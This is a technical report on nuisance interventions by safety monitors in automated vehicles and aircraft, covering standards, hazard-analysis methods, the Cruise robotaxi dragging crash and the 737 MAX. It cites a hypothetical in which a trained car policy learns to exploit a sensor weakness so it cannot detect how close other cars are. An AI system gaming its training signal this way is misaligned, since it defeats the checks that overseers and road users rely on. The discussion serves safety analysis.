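A car's emergency braking system can usually respond to an internal fault by switching itself off and telling the driver, who is still in control. A driverless car cannot respond by switching off its steering or braking, because losing either is itself dangerous. In ISO 26262, a requirement to keep a function working because its loss would be dangerous is called a safety-related availability requirement. Part 10 of the 2018 edition gives guidance on these requirements.

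Engineers first ask whether losing the function could lead to a hazardous event. If so, they need a design that tolerates the fault, at least for a while. The car might continue at reduced speed on a second steering computer until it reaches a lay-by. Engineers must also determine how long the car can rely on the reduced function, since it would have no backup if a second fault occurred during that time.

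This guidance applies to nuisance interventions because many monitors stop the car whenever they detect a system fault. Suppose self-tests find a fault once every 1,000 hours, and one fault in ten requires an immediate stop. A monitor that always stops in the lane makes nine needless emergency stops in 10,000 hours. A design that can keep driving for two minutes replaces most of those stops with planned exits from the road.

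### Needless braking without a fault under ISO 21448

A car can brake needlessly even when no part has failed. A radar may work to specification and still return a strong echo from a steel plate in the road, and a monitor without lane information may brake for a parked car outside the vehicle's path. ISO 21448, whose first full edition appeared in 2022, covers such cases under "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It calls the weakness in the design a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition. In the radar example, the insufficiency is the radar's inability to tell a flat plate from a car, and the triggering condition is the plate.

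Developers look for triggering conditions they can foresee and test the car against each one. They also have to provide evidence that unforeseen conditions are rare enough. For this they need an acceptance criterion, which is the amount of harm that is tolerable, and a validation target, which is the amount of testing that would show the criterion is met. The acceptance criterion may be based on accident statistics, on the principle that the new system should be no worse than what it replaces.

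To connect the two, developers work backwards from the harm to the braking that leads to it. If *A* is the tolerable rate of harm, the tolerable rate of needless braking is

*R* = *A* / (*P*<sub>E</sub> × *P*<sub>C</sub> × *P*<sub>S</sub>).

*P*<sub>E</sub> is the probability that the car brakes needlessly in a situation where this could cause harm, such as when another vehicle is close behind. *P*<sub>C</sub> is the probability that the driver behind can't avoid a collision, and *P*<sub>S</sub> is the probability that the collision injures someone.

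The values in this example are invented and do not come from the standard. Suppose the acceptance criterion is one injury from needless braking per 50 million hours. Another vehicle is close behind 20% of the time, its driver fails to avoid a collision in 5% of those cases, and 10% of the collisions injure someone. One needless braking event in 1,000 then causes an injury, so the car can brake needlessly at most once per 50,000 hours. By the 3/*T* rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 hours of driving without needless braking, or 7.5 million kilometres at 50 km/h.

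| Drivers behind who fail to avoid a collision | Tolerable rate of needless braking | Driving without an event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 per 5,000 hours | 750,000 km |
| 5% | 1 per 50,000 hours | 7.5 million km |
| 20% | 1 per 200,000 hours | 30 million km |

The table shows how much the target depends on a number that developers may know only roughly. If gentler braking under the half-second limit reduced *P*<sub>C</sub> from 5% to 0.5%, the target would permit ten times as many needless interventions and the test distance would fall by 90%. A car could therefore meet the acceptance criterion while annoying its driver far more often. The calculation covers only injuries, so the developer still needs a separate limit based on what drivers accept.

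### Monitors around learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in 2024, applies ideas from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle functions that use machine learning. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the learned component, show that its data and training support them, and track its behaviour after release. The design can include a monitor, a conventional backup channel or a detector of unfamiliar inputs, but the developer has to show that it reduces the risk. A monitor that brakes for every unfamiliar input would add the hazard of unneeded braking, which the developer would have to assess under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

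UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), is a US standard for the safety of vehicles that drive without human supervision. Developers have to build a safety case, and they choose the measures that will show whether its claims still hold once the vehicle is in service. The rate of needless emergency stops would be a natural measure for a monitored controller.

Neither document is known to set a numerical limit on nuisance interventions. A common limit would be hard to write, since a delivery robot and a lorry can tolerate very different rates. But when developers choose their own limits, two companies can follow the same document and accept rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. An outsider can therefore learn little about needless braking from a claim of conformity without also seeing the chosen limit and the reasons for it.

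### False reactions under UN Regulation 152

UN Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, and countries that apply it use it to approve new models. According to a 2020 copy hosted by MarkLines, an automotive information company, the system should not warn or brake falsely on real roads so much that drivers are tempted to turn it off. The regulation doesn't give a rate at which drivers would turn the system off. The F-16's developers had the same concern about false interventions.

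An appendix describes false-reaction scenarios. In 2019 Japan objected that the original ones came from the regulation for heavy vehicles on main roads, and that nobody had checked that they suited light vehicles in towns, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Cars in cities turn across junctions a few metres from waiting cars every day, which lorries on motorways rarely do. Japan was also concerned about a provision that prohibited any collision warning when no collision was imminent. A warning has to come early to be useful, when it is often unclear whether a collision will happen.

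The following February, a Japanese government laboratory and the French test centre UTAC submitted papers on false-reaction testing to the working group, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A revision of the appendix took effect on 30 September 2021 and also added provisions on automatic deactivation of the system. The revised scenarios are everyday manoeuvres, such as turning at a junction while an oncoming car waits, following a car that turns off the road, and rounding a bend with a guard rail and a stationary object beyond it. The manufacturer explains how the system avoids reacting and supplies evidence, which may include simulations, road data and track tests.

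India's national standard, AISC's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System* (2026), refers to Regulation 152 and also has an appendix of false-reaction scenarios. The subject is still open at the UN. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists a French paper of September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention, along with proposed amendments from several countries.

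Simulation and road data can cover many more situations than a track test, but the approval authority has to judge whether this evidence is good enough, and two authorities may disagree.

### The two false-activation tests in FMVSS 127

In the US, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 requires new light vehicles to brake automatically in emergencies for other vehicles and pedestrians, and includes two tests that measure false activation (eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*).

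In one test, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, and lies flat in the middle of the car's path. In the other test, the car drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart. This pass-through test resembles the experiment with an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, and a monitor that brakes for any nearby object would probably fail it.

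Testers run both scenarios with and without braking by the driver. When the driver brakes, they press the pedal 1.1 seconds before the car would reach the plate or the gap, which is then about 24 metres away. They press hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g without automatic braking. The car passes if automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s², to any deceleration from the driver's braking.

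The rule limits peak deceleration but sets no separate limit on how long the braking lasts or how much speed the car loses. A car that braked needlessly at 0.24 g for three seconds would slow from 80 to about 55 km/h and still pass. Typical Tesla complaints range from a loss of 16 km/h over three seconds, which averages 0.15 g and would pass, to a loss of 32 km/h in one second, which averages 0.9 g and would fail. A false warning without braking also passes.

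FMVSS 127 removes most of the driver's ability to switch off automatic emergency braking. Manufacturers may not provide a control that takes the system below the required performance, with exceptions such as police vehicles, towing and low-range four-wheel drive. In most cases the system must return to its normal setting each time the driver starts the car. These rules protect pedestrians from drivers who would turn the system off out of impatience, but they also leave manufacturers with one less sign that the nuisance rate is too high, because annoyed drivers generally can't turn it off.

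### Industry objections and the regulator's replies

The dispute over false activation has been mainly about the collision tests in NHTSA's rule. A car must avoid a stationary vehicle from up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h when the driver brakes. Regulation 152 requires full avoidance only up to about 40 km/h and allows an impact at reduced speed above that. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (NHTSA, 2024), the notice that introduced the rule, records the objections and the agency's answers.

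Several manufacturers and suppliers argued that the higher speeds would cause more false positives. Porsche and Volkswagen expected more premature or unnecessary braking on real roads. Aptiv, a supplier, wanted a limit of 50 km/h and repeat trials, and Mobileye preferred to require a speed reduction in two runs out of three. Honda and Bosch pointed out that sensors have trouble identifying objects at the necessary distance.

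A car travelling at speed *v* that can decelerate at *b* must start braking at least *v*/(2*b*) seconds before it would otherwise hit a stationary object. At 8 m/s², that is 0.7 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h. Doubling the speed doubles how far ahead in time the system must predict and quadruples the distance at which it must recognise the object.

NHTSA replied that a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid had already avoided every collision with stationary and slower-moving vehicles at the proposed speeds. When a vehicle 12 metres ahead braked hard from 80 km/h, the Corolla avoided contact in two runs out of five and hit it at about 5 km/h or less in the other three. The agency also noted that manufacturers seemed to limit false positives mainly by making their systems less responsive at high speed. It expected better sensors and five years of development to make this unnecessary.

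The Corolla's results are good evidence that a production car can avoid these collisions, but they don't show how often the same car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. In its objection, Ford reported that an internal study in Germany had found more rear-end collisions after automatic braking when the speed difference exceeded 60 km/h, but it supplied no data, and NHTSA could not find the study. The agency added that it was plausible that no such crash would happen if every vehicle had a compliant system. Equipping every vehicle would take many years of fleet replacement, and it would not help a motorcyclist behind the braking car.

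Manufacturers also feared that earlier braking would interfere with drivers who were about to steer around an obstacle. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, estimated that avoiding a collision by steering takes as much time as braking at about 35 km/h, and said that drivers typically begin to act more than 1.7 seconds before impact. Whether the system would have to brake earlier than that depends on how quickly the car can slow down. At 80 km/h, a car that decelerates at 8 m/s² can start braking 1.4 seconds before impact, but one that decelerates at 6 m/s² has to start at about 1.9 seconds.

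NHTSA answered that a driver who is inattentive until the last moment is unlikely to steer safely, and that manufacturers may let emergency steering weaken or cancel the braking outside the tests. The first point is reasonable when braking is actually needed. But nuisance interventions often involve an attentive driver who intends to change lanes late, and only the permission to let steering override braking helps that driver.

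NHTSA kept the speed requirements, but in November 2024 it granted parts of the petitions against the rule, clarifying the requirements for warning signals and correcting a pedestrian test. The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change. Some trade reports described the extension as settled, but FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* gives the new dates as part of a notice of proposed rulemaking. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high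 speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The test results weaken the case for NHTSA's earlier reliance on one successful car.

The Alliance welcomed the proposal but wants substantial changes. Its president said the current standard would make braking unpredictable and erratic, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that NHTSA is open to data on the risks of unexpected braking, so the agency may now obtain the evidence that both sides lacked.

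### Why passing track tests does not establish a rate

Running each of the two false-activation tests once with manual braking and once without makes four runs. Each run covers a little over 110 metres, and all four cover about 450 metres. If the car passes all four, and each run is treated as a random draw from similar encounters, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 53%.

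More runs would tighten the bound for those encounters but would not give a rate per kilometre. Calculating that rate would require knowing how often cars meet steel plates, narrow gaps and everything else that might trigger the brakes. The rule's test conditions exclude many of these other triggers. Testers use a dry, straight track in daylight, with no rain or fog, no low sun ahead or behind, no overhead structures and no other objects within 7.4 metres of the path. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, truck drivers have reported false activations from the shadows of overpasses and from guard rails on bends, neither of which could occur on such a track.

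FMVSS 127 lists three collision scenarios with vehicles and six with pedestrians, most of them over a range of speeds and some in darkness, but only two false-activation scenarios, both at a single speed in daylight. A manufacturer that tunes a system to pass every test therefore has much more reason to avoid missed interventions than needless ones.

NHTSA estimates that the rule will prevent 24,321 non-fatal injuries a year. Needless braking would cause roughly as many if the higher test speeds led to one extra event per 185,000 kilometres, assuming that US light vehicles drive 4.5 trillion kilometres a year and that one needless braking event in 1,000 injures someone. This comparison leaves out the 362 deaths that NHTSA also expects the rule to prevent. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 555,000 kilometres of driving without a needless braking event, over a million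 times the distance covered in the four runs.

Track tests are still useful because they catch known triggering conditions and a regulator can repeat them on a car bought from a dealer. US law requires motor vehicle safety standards to use objective terms, which favours measuring deceleration over judging a manufacturer's evidence. NHTSA's notice discusses two alternatives, process documentation and required data storage, but the final text includes neither. Stored records of activations could have supplied part of the missing rate of unneeded interventions.

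### Aviation standards for runtime assurance and machine learning

Aircraft designers assess what happens when a function acts unnecessarily as well as when it fails to act. For large aeroplanes, the worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The limits are roughly one failure per 100,000 flight hours for a "major" effect, one per 10 million for a "hazardous" one and one per billion for a "catastrophic" one. A needless pull-up might be major at cruising height and hazardous just before landing, so the same fault can have different limits in different phases of flight. These limits apply to failures, so a system that works as designed but activates over-cautiously needs a separate limit, such as the one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours that LeClair and colleagues proposed for light aircraft in cruise.

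ASTM F3269 describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex aircraft function with runtime assurance. Its 2021 edition sets out an architecture like Simplex, with a recovery function as the fallback. Designers can share this architecture, but each aircraft needs its own boundary, and the position of that boundary largely determines how often the recovery function takes over needlessly.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard on machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers how developers train, verify and approve learned components. In *GURU*, a November 2026 preprint from a company that sells monitored AI systems, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues describe the standard as still in development.

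The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency released its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for consultation.

Grosvenor and colleagues argue that these documents, together with guidance for nuclear power and spacecraft, converge on an independent check of every consequential action by a learned component, with a human who can override it. They acknowledge that the sources range from research papers to proposed rules and do not form a single certification regime. Their five common requirements include the runtime check and the handling of unfamiliar inputs, but no limit on how often the check may block a safe action.

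In the table, a dagger marks entries that rest at least partly on secondary accounts instead of the document's own text.

| Document | Treatment of an unneeded intervention | Number required |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018)† | Hazard, if a malfunction causes it | No overall rate; hardware-fault targets, such as one per 100 million hours at level D |
| ISO 21448 (2022)† | Hazard, even without a fault | No fixed rate; the developer sets the criterion and the validation target |
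| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024)† | Hazard, if the developer's analysis identifies it | None known |
| UL 4600 (2023)† | Hazard, if the developer's analysis identifies it | None known |
| UN Regulation 152 (as amended)† | Performance matter | No rate known |
| FMVSS 127 (text of August 2026) | Performance matter | Less than 0.25 g of added braking in two scenarios; no rate |
| ASTM F3269 (2021)† | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
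| ARP6983/ED-324 (in development)† | Open until publication | None in force |
| EASA concept paper (second issue, 2024)† | Not confirmed | None known |

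## Where hazard analysis fails for learned components

Needless braking can count as a hazard under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but developers still have to find out how it can happen and judge how serious it is. Their hazard-analysis methods were designed for machines made of specified parts, and a neural network does not fit that description well.

### Three methods and six premises

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each part of a system, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure on the whole system. For a braking monitor, one entry might be that the LiDAR reports an object that doesn't exist, so the monitor triggers the fallback and the car stops in its lane.

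Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is ISO 26262's procedure for rating hazards by severity, exposure and controllability. Unlike FMEA, it starts from a malfunction of the whole vehicle, such as unintended braking.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control. STPA can reveal unsafe interactions between components that all work correctly (*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, 2026). In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) describe five steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe commands, work out why the system might give them, and derive safety requirements.

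Analyses of a monitored controller commonly rest on six premises:

- The intended function is specified, so engineers can recognise a deviation from it.
- Engineers can list the ways the system can fail.
- They can assign each failure to a part and give it a rate.
- The monitor and the policy fail independently.
- The fallback reaches a safe state in every context.
- The system they analysed stays the same after retraining.

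STPA needs fewer of these than FMEA does, because it requires neither a broken part nor a failure rate.

### When there is no full specification

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that the standard assumes a complete specification of each software component. A learned component has a training set instead, which covers only some of the situations the component will encounter. Writing a more careful specification wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can fully define by rules a category like "pedestrian", which people learn partly from examples.

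They propose specifying as much as possible. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall would reject a 4-metre shadow mistaken for a pedestrian, but not a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus. Developers can also write detailed requirements for the training data and measure how well the data cover them.

Salay and colleagues also checked the software techniques in ISO 26262, 34 of which apply to individual units. Some, such as testing at boundary values, work without modification because the tester needs only inputs and outputs. Others, such as the rule against using a variable name more than once, have no equivalent for learned components. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) then adapted each requirement in the standard's software part and added new ones to fill gaps.

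A monitor can have a complete specification even if the policy has none, as with the rule *v*² ≤ 2*d* for the car and the wall. But a complete specification doesn't help engineers recognise over-cautious interventions. In the neighbouring-lane experiment, an engineer who compared the monitor's nine needless stops with its specification would have found no deviation.

Recognising nuisance stops requires evidence from outside the monitor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world, notes that counting false alarms requires independent labels of failures or their early signs. It adds that an alarm is not false just because the intervention prevented the failure.

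### Listing failures by command

A learned component at first seems easy to enter in an FMEA. Salay and colleagues argue that faults in its training or structure can have only one effect, a wrong output for some input. Ordinary software mostly fails in the same way, so they see no need for a new kind of failure analysis.

The failure mode "wrong output" is too broad to guide a design. Engineers need to know which inputs cause it, and training can produce causes that nobody expected. Salay and colleagues describe a car that is penalized in training for driving too close to others and might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it can't detect how close it is. Classifications of learned policies' failures are also provisional. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presents a monitor for two categories, erratic behaviour and lack of progress on the task, and acknowledges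 that these may not cover every failure.

STPA avoids part of this problem by starting from the commands, which are few, instead of the causes. Analysts consider whether harm could follow if a command is missing, unnecessary, badly timed or of the wrong duration. The table applies this to the command "brake fully" from a runtime monitor in a car.

| Command to brake fully | Example of an unsafe context | Possible harm | Kind of error |
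|---|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A child runs into the road and the policy does not react | The car hits the child | Missed intervention |
| Given when not needed | The lane is clear and a motorcyclist is close behind | The motorcyclist hits the car | Nuisance intervention |
| Given too early | A pedestrian is still well back from the kerb | A vehicle behind hits the car | Nuisance intervention if the pedestrian would have stopped |
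| Given too late | A stationary lorry is already within braking distance | The car hits the lorry at reduced speed | Missed intervention |
| Stopped too soon | The monitor briefly loses sight of the obstacle | The policy accelerates into it | Premature release |
| Held too long | The danger has passed and the car stands in a live lane | A vehicle behind hits the car | Defect of the fallback |

Companies have had to report the hazard in the second row. The robotaxi company Cruise filed a *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* after an investigation into hard braking, and the report gives the risk as a rear-end collision with a road user following closely.

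Analysts then ask why the monitor might give each unsafe command. It might brake on a clear road because of a LiDAR reflection, which calls for a better sensor or a second one. It might also brake because it lacks lane information, which calls for a map or lane detector, or because the policy passes parked cars more closely than the margin allows, which calls for a change to the policy or the margin. An FMEA limited to broken parts would miss the last two causes.

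Analysts can list every command a monitor could issue even if they can't list every reason it might issue one. For example, analysts who have never considered that low winter sun could trigger braking can still require the monitor not to brake fully on a clear road, and can count how often it does.

### Giving each failure a part and a rate

STPA can identify a nuisance intervention as a hazard but can't estimate how often it occurs. Senczyszyn and colleagues define an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The analysis therefore records a monitor that brakes needlessly once in ten hours the same way as one that does so once in 100,000 hours, even though the first may need major changes before it can go on the road and the second may need none.

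Engineers using an FMEA or a fault tree, which traces an accident back to combinations of failures, normally get frequencies by giving each part a failure rate. Salay and colleagues found that this approach fails for end-to-end learning, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. If such a car brakes needlessly, there may be no separate obstacle detector to which engineers can trace the fault. Functions may form inside the network during training, but they can change arbitrarily when developers retrain it on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning.

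Developers who use end-to-end learning anyway can treat the whole network as one part. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) takes a similar approach to a learned component that detects a sign in camera images. Its fault tree has separate events for false and missed detections, and it classes both as insufficient performance rather than random hardware failure. Having separate events lets a developer set a specific limit for nuisance interventions.

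The developer still has to obtain the numbers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* warns that estimates for reliable components need large amounts of data, and that engineers should state how uncertain each estimate is. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that, under the most favourable assumptions, it would take 1.5 trillion labelled images to show directly that a car's perception is safe enough, measured by fatal accidents. Labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's annual economic output. Needless braking should take far less data to measure, because it is much more common than fatal accidents.

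A rate measured under deliberately difficult conditions applies only to those conditions. Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted STPA to policies that learn by trial and error, and applied it to a simulated delivery drone trained for 20 million time steps. They divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing to test each phase separately. They systematically varied conditions, with winds of up to 40 miles per hour, sensor delays of up to five frames, and up to half the field of view blocked. They report that the method revealed potential loss scenarios that standard evaluations can miss, but people still have to interpret the results, and the method gives no formal guarantee.

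Suppose a drone's monitor makes needless stops in 0%, 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% of test flights at five increasing wind strengths. The test average is 12.2%. If only 4% of real flights meet the third strength, 0.9% the fourth and 0.1% the fifth, the rate in service is 0.18%, almost 70 times lower. The tests show which winds cause needless stops, but the developer also needs weather records to estimate the rate in service.

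### Shared perception and the loss of independence

A monitor protects against the policy's errors only if it doesn't make the same errors at the same time. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, observes that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often rely on its perception without checking it. If the policy and the monitor use the same object list and a pedestrian is missing from it, the monitor will approve a path that hits the pedestrian.

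For their formal guarantee, Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume that the original version of their monitor never produces a fault within its verified domain. When the monitor uses the policy's lane estimates, they drop this assumption and prove that the guarantee still holds if the way the monitor uses those estimates meets an independence condition. Engineers then have to show that the real system meets that condition.

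Giving each channel its own neural network may not be enough. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks on standard sets of small images, such as handwritten characters, and measured how often they failed on the same images. Even when the networks differed in training data, structure and starting values, the most diverse ones had an error correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together. Using simulated views from different sensors reduced the correlation more, but not enough to give the benefit of independent channels. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

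If two networks each miss 1% of obstacles independently, both miss 0.01% of obstacles. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.60%, about 60 times as many.

The correlation also removes most of the saving in test data from using two channels. It takes about 300 million scenes without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 100 million. If two channels fail independently, each only needs a failure rate below one in 10,000, which takes about 37,000 failure-free scenes per channel to show. If the correlation were 0.6 at these low error rates too, each channel would need about 220 million scenes. These experiments used toy images, so 0.6 is not an estimate for cars, but they show that separate training doesn't establish independence.

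The best response is to build the channels differently and then measure whether their errors coincide. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) concluded that a single learned channel on a driverless freight train could not meet the hazard rate for safety integrity level 3. They proposed adding a second channel that uses conventional image processing without AI, but they still require a statistical test of independence because fog can defeat both channels. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the final recovery controller uses a separate set of measurements, so it can keep working after the main perception fails, but its safety guarantee holds only if the monitor detects the perception fault.

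A developer who makes a monitor more independent of the policy should expect fewer shared misses but more nuisance interventions. Suppose the policy and the monitor each detect a nonexistent obstacle in 1% of scenes, and the monitor overrides the policy whenever it alone detects one. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.99% of scenes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it happens in only 0.40%, because the policy often makes the same mistake and brakes by itself. Total needless braking, from either source, is also higher with independent errors, at 1.99% of scenes compared with 1.40%.

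### When the fallback is not safe

Self-driving cars usually fall back to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that such a stop is not a safe state if the remaining risk exceeds the accepted level. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, while the hard shoulder usually involves the least risk.

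*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects incidents in which stopping caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, a robotaxi reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. The incidents come from news reports and public records, so they show that the premise that stopping is safe can fail, but not how often it does.

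Moving out of the way can be worse. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane; braking at once would have avoided contact |
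| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h and classified the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw that it was already pulling over |
| 8.8 | It came to rest after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

She survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi stopped only because it detected abnormal wheel movement, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

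Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) shows that after a collision, the company's software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. It wrongly chose to pull over because it had misread the collision. The braking had responded to a real demand, but the pull-over that followed was a spurious intervention. In its recall notice, NHTSA (2023) warns that additional movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

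According to Koopman, the technical report identified no hardware or software failure. A search for broken parts would therefore not have found this hazard. An STPA table for the command "pull over" could have listed it under "given when not needed" if the analysts had considered a person under the car.

Making the fallback depend on context helps only if the system can identify the context, which is hardest just after a collision. In the Cruise robotaxi crash, the car's own body partly hid the pedestrian from its LiDAR, and although a side camera showed her legs, the software neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff before moving again, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. Staff connected within five seconds, so the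 wait might have been brief.

Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so quickly. If so, an attempt to reduce the nuisance of stopped cars contributed to much worse harm. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 16 to 160 million kilometres. It changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it is.

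### After retraining

A hazard analysis describes the system that engineers examined, but developers retrain learned policies repeatedly. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different network even from the same data. Two networks may behave similarly but differ greatly internally, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. For instance, if engineers traced needless braking to a particular group of connections, that group might do something else after retraining.

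Retraining can also affect a monitor whose code has not changed. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* depends on both the policy and the learned certificate, so the researchers retrained the two together for one simulated system. Afterward, no run from the sampled starting states raised an alarm.

Senczyszyn and colleagues test every phase of the mission again after each round of retraining and revise the list of unsafe actions. This works best when the tests are automated, since people still have to interpret the results. The general parts of the analysis stay valid longer. A needless full stop in front of a motorcyclist is a hazard whatever the policy has learned, so the rows of the STPA table still apply, but analysts have to recheck the reasons, the rates and possibly the monitor's coverage.

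### The 737 MAX and the pilots' reactions

Engineers can identify an unneeded intervention as a hazard and still underestimate it. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which followed programmed rules rather than learned ones. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the reading stayed high after the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

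According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified activation without a command as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls without exceptional skill, act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and follow memorised procedures. These assumptions were consistent with the regulator's rules and guidance.

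Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, as MCAS would. It didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could make MCAS move the stabiliser. In real flight, the same sensor error also shook the control column and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The aircraft automatically pitched nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. In March 2019, a similar sensor error, this time of about 59 degrees, preceded the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses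 on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions.

The classification determined how rare the failure had to be. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must be about 10,000 times rarer than a major one. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots. It based its findings on preliminary information and faulted both the assessment process, which other manufacturers also used, and Boeing's use of it.

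Controllability ratings for cars depend on similar assumptions about drivers. A failed LiDAR might make the monitor brake, switch off lane keeping and set off three warnings at once. If the developer tests only the braking, with a driver who has nothing else to deal with, the hazard will seem easier to control than it is.

### Hazard analysis by language models

Hazard analysis takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried using language models for some of the work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, built free software for this and report high accuracy on real STPA models made by engineers and researchers. Agreement with existing analyses is evidence that the tool can save time, but it doesn't show that the tool finds hazards the engineers missed.

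In a larger test, *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial HARA projects, all concerning a car that accelerates or applies drive force unintentionally. Certified engineers had described the hazard in each case and rated its severity, exposure and controllability. Two reviewers checked every case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

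Nine language models then analysed 1,000 of the cases. Each prompt included three solved examples, and in a second round the models also had to write out their reasoning. Wu and colleagues scored the integrity levels with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 0.261. The highest accuracy was 53%, from a version of Qwen3.5.

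The models judged controllability very poorly, with a best score of 0.216. In one case, a car was already slowing down when a pedestrian crossed 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged this easy to control and assigned level B, but one model gave it the worst controllability rating, which raised the result to level D. Thirteen of the 18 combinations of model and prompt did worse on controllability than a few simple rules based on whether a driver was present and how far away the other road user was.

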